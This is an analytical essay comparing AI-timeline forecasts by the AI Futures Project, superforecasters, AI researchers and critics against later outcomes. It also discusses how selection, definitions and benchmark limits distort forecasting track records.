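| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
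| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland cited corrections to the model and evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, and better data |
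| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The table changes milestones halfway down, which makes it harder to read. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) links the two milestones by reporting that the AGI medians also moved earlier by about a year and a half that April. The November forecast of a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 is a big change for Lifland, who at the start of the year gave even odds that it would come after 2034.

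The older record is the best answer to a sceptic who suspects that forecasters will always have an excuse for moving the date. Kokotajlo's median in November 2020 was 2030, and according to AI Futures Project it stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 through every revision up to January 2026. If it had always stayed ten years away, it would now be 2036. His median was much later before 2020, at around 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was still 2060 in 2021. Over the whole period the forecasts have mostly moved earlier, and the delay in 2025 partly reversed that.

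Lifland and colleagues' model can also fail, and it did. They announced themselves that it had treated the speed-up they inferred from METR's report as very unlikely, which people protecting a theory don't usually do.

The size of the swings is more worrying. If a forecaster handles evidence well, the changes in a probability should on average be no larger than the uncertainty they remove. For an event with probability p,

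expected sum of squared changes in p = p(1 − p) at the start − expected p(1 − p) at the end

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance, cuts that to 15% and then raises it to 50%. The squared changes are 0.0625 and 0.1225, which add up to 0.185, yet the forecaster's uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), has risen slightly from 0.24 to 0.25. One path like this may be bad luck, but a forecaster who produces them regularly is overreacting to the news. Two large reversals are too few to tell whether the AI Futures Project does this, but its medians have swung by years and are likely to swing again.

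The reason for the latest change of date is also hard for outsiders to check. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a public curve supports METR's figure for the faster rise in benchmark scores, but there is far less public evidence for how much of that speedup AI caused.

Events could refute some of these forecasts sooner than others. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030, so he could be clearly wrong within four years. Lifland's 90% point was October 2070, so even a run of slow years this decade would not contradict his forecast. The November forecast is much easier to test, because every author now thinks a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not to arrive in 2027.

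The forecast is conditional, which makes it harder to prove wrong. Since August the team has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically possible, and the November version assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a sensible thing to forecast, and the team says it had been unclear about the question before. But the team is also campaigning for a pause, which would make it impossible to test the 2027 forecast. A smaller slowdown, like the one at OpenAI in 2026, would leave both sides room to argue over whether the forecast was right.

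### The forecasters who expected less

Todd found that most of the large forecasting errors of the past 18 months came from people who expected too little progress, although company leaders attract the most attention when they miss a date. Superforecasters, who have proven records of predicting political and economic events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The first six rows below come from Todd and Williams. The last two come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which scored 421 people's survey predictions for the year ahead.

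| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters, 2022) | July 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
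| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey median) | $30.4 billion |
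| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | 2% (survey median) | 0.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad error alone might have been bad luck. That explanation is less plausible because the error is one of a series, nearly all in the same direction.

The survey forecast for mathematics was much further off. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences responded, and their median estimate was that AI would take about 29 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. It actually took 21 months. Then in November, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven. Sceptics often quote surveys of this kind for their late dates, such as 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The respondents know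 how AI works, but they judged the timing poorly on the one famous milestone that has since been reached.

Prominent critics' forecasts were no more accurate. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Williams, a sceptic about superintelligence, now says responsible sceptics should stop confidently predicting that AI is about to hit a wall.

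Todd also underestimated the pace of progress, despite arguing in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. Progress had sped up in 2024, but it was unclear whether that would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were a compromise between the old pace and the new one. Todd's other mistake was to expect scores to rise by a fixed number of percentage points each year. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year and keeps doubling, it reaches 32% after four years, while a forecaster who adds two points a year expects 10%. Only Todd's revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

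The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that by May both groups on its panel expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

The sceptics were right about the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and few effects have appeared. But Todd also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, so the sceptics' correct prediction doesn't favour their view of what comes next.

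In Epoch AI's survey, the half of respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmark scores about as well as those who expected this later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was within the range of chance. A person can predict next year's scores accurately and still be wrong about the next decade, because the long-range dispute is largely about what the scores mean.

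### What distorts the record

Company leaders gain when people believe that AI is moving fast and that their past predictions came true, as Redwood Research points out about Amodei. Critics such as Gary Marcus have reputations to protect too, but no company's share price depends on their predictions. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic also asks the public to trust its account of AI's dangers. It would prefer the company to define and publish its share of AI-written code in a formal document, so that nobody has to rely on interviews. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes that this prediction will have clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of several things, one of which is to automate AI research almost completely.

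Definitions matter at least as much. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists" and that hospitals should stop training new ones. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The advice was certainly bad, but a count of radiologists can't show whether software reads scans better than they do, which is what Hinton predicted. The verdict depends on the difference between capability and employment, which Hinton didn't address in his prediction.

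The choice of forecasts can determine how accurate forecasters appear. By August 2026 the Ledger had settled five predictions, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. With so few cases, a 20% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The Ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, and bold forecasters tend to choose short deadlines, so it records optimists' mistakes first. Musk's date has passed, but the entry for Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thought human-level AI was about a decade away, will stay open for years. Todd's comparison favors the optimists because it draws heavily on benchmarks and revenue, where AI has done best.

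These comparisons rely mostly on benchmarks because anyone can look up a score, but a score may mean less than it seems to. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites a METR study of SWE-bench Verified, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. When solutions were judged by the maintainers' standards instead, one model's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about eight. OpenAI has also stopped recommending the benchmark, partly because models had seen solutions in training.

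Social effects are harder to score and seem harder to predict. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people in an earlier forecasting tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated most other indicators, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Respondents to the 2025 survey also overestimated public concern, which was less than a third of what they forecast. But they underestimated revenue, even though they took AI more seriously than almost anyone. They had worked from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even with the correct $6.4 billion and their usual top growth rate of threefold a year, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold.
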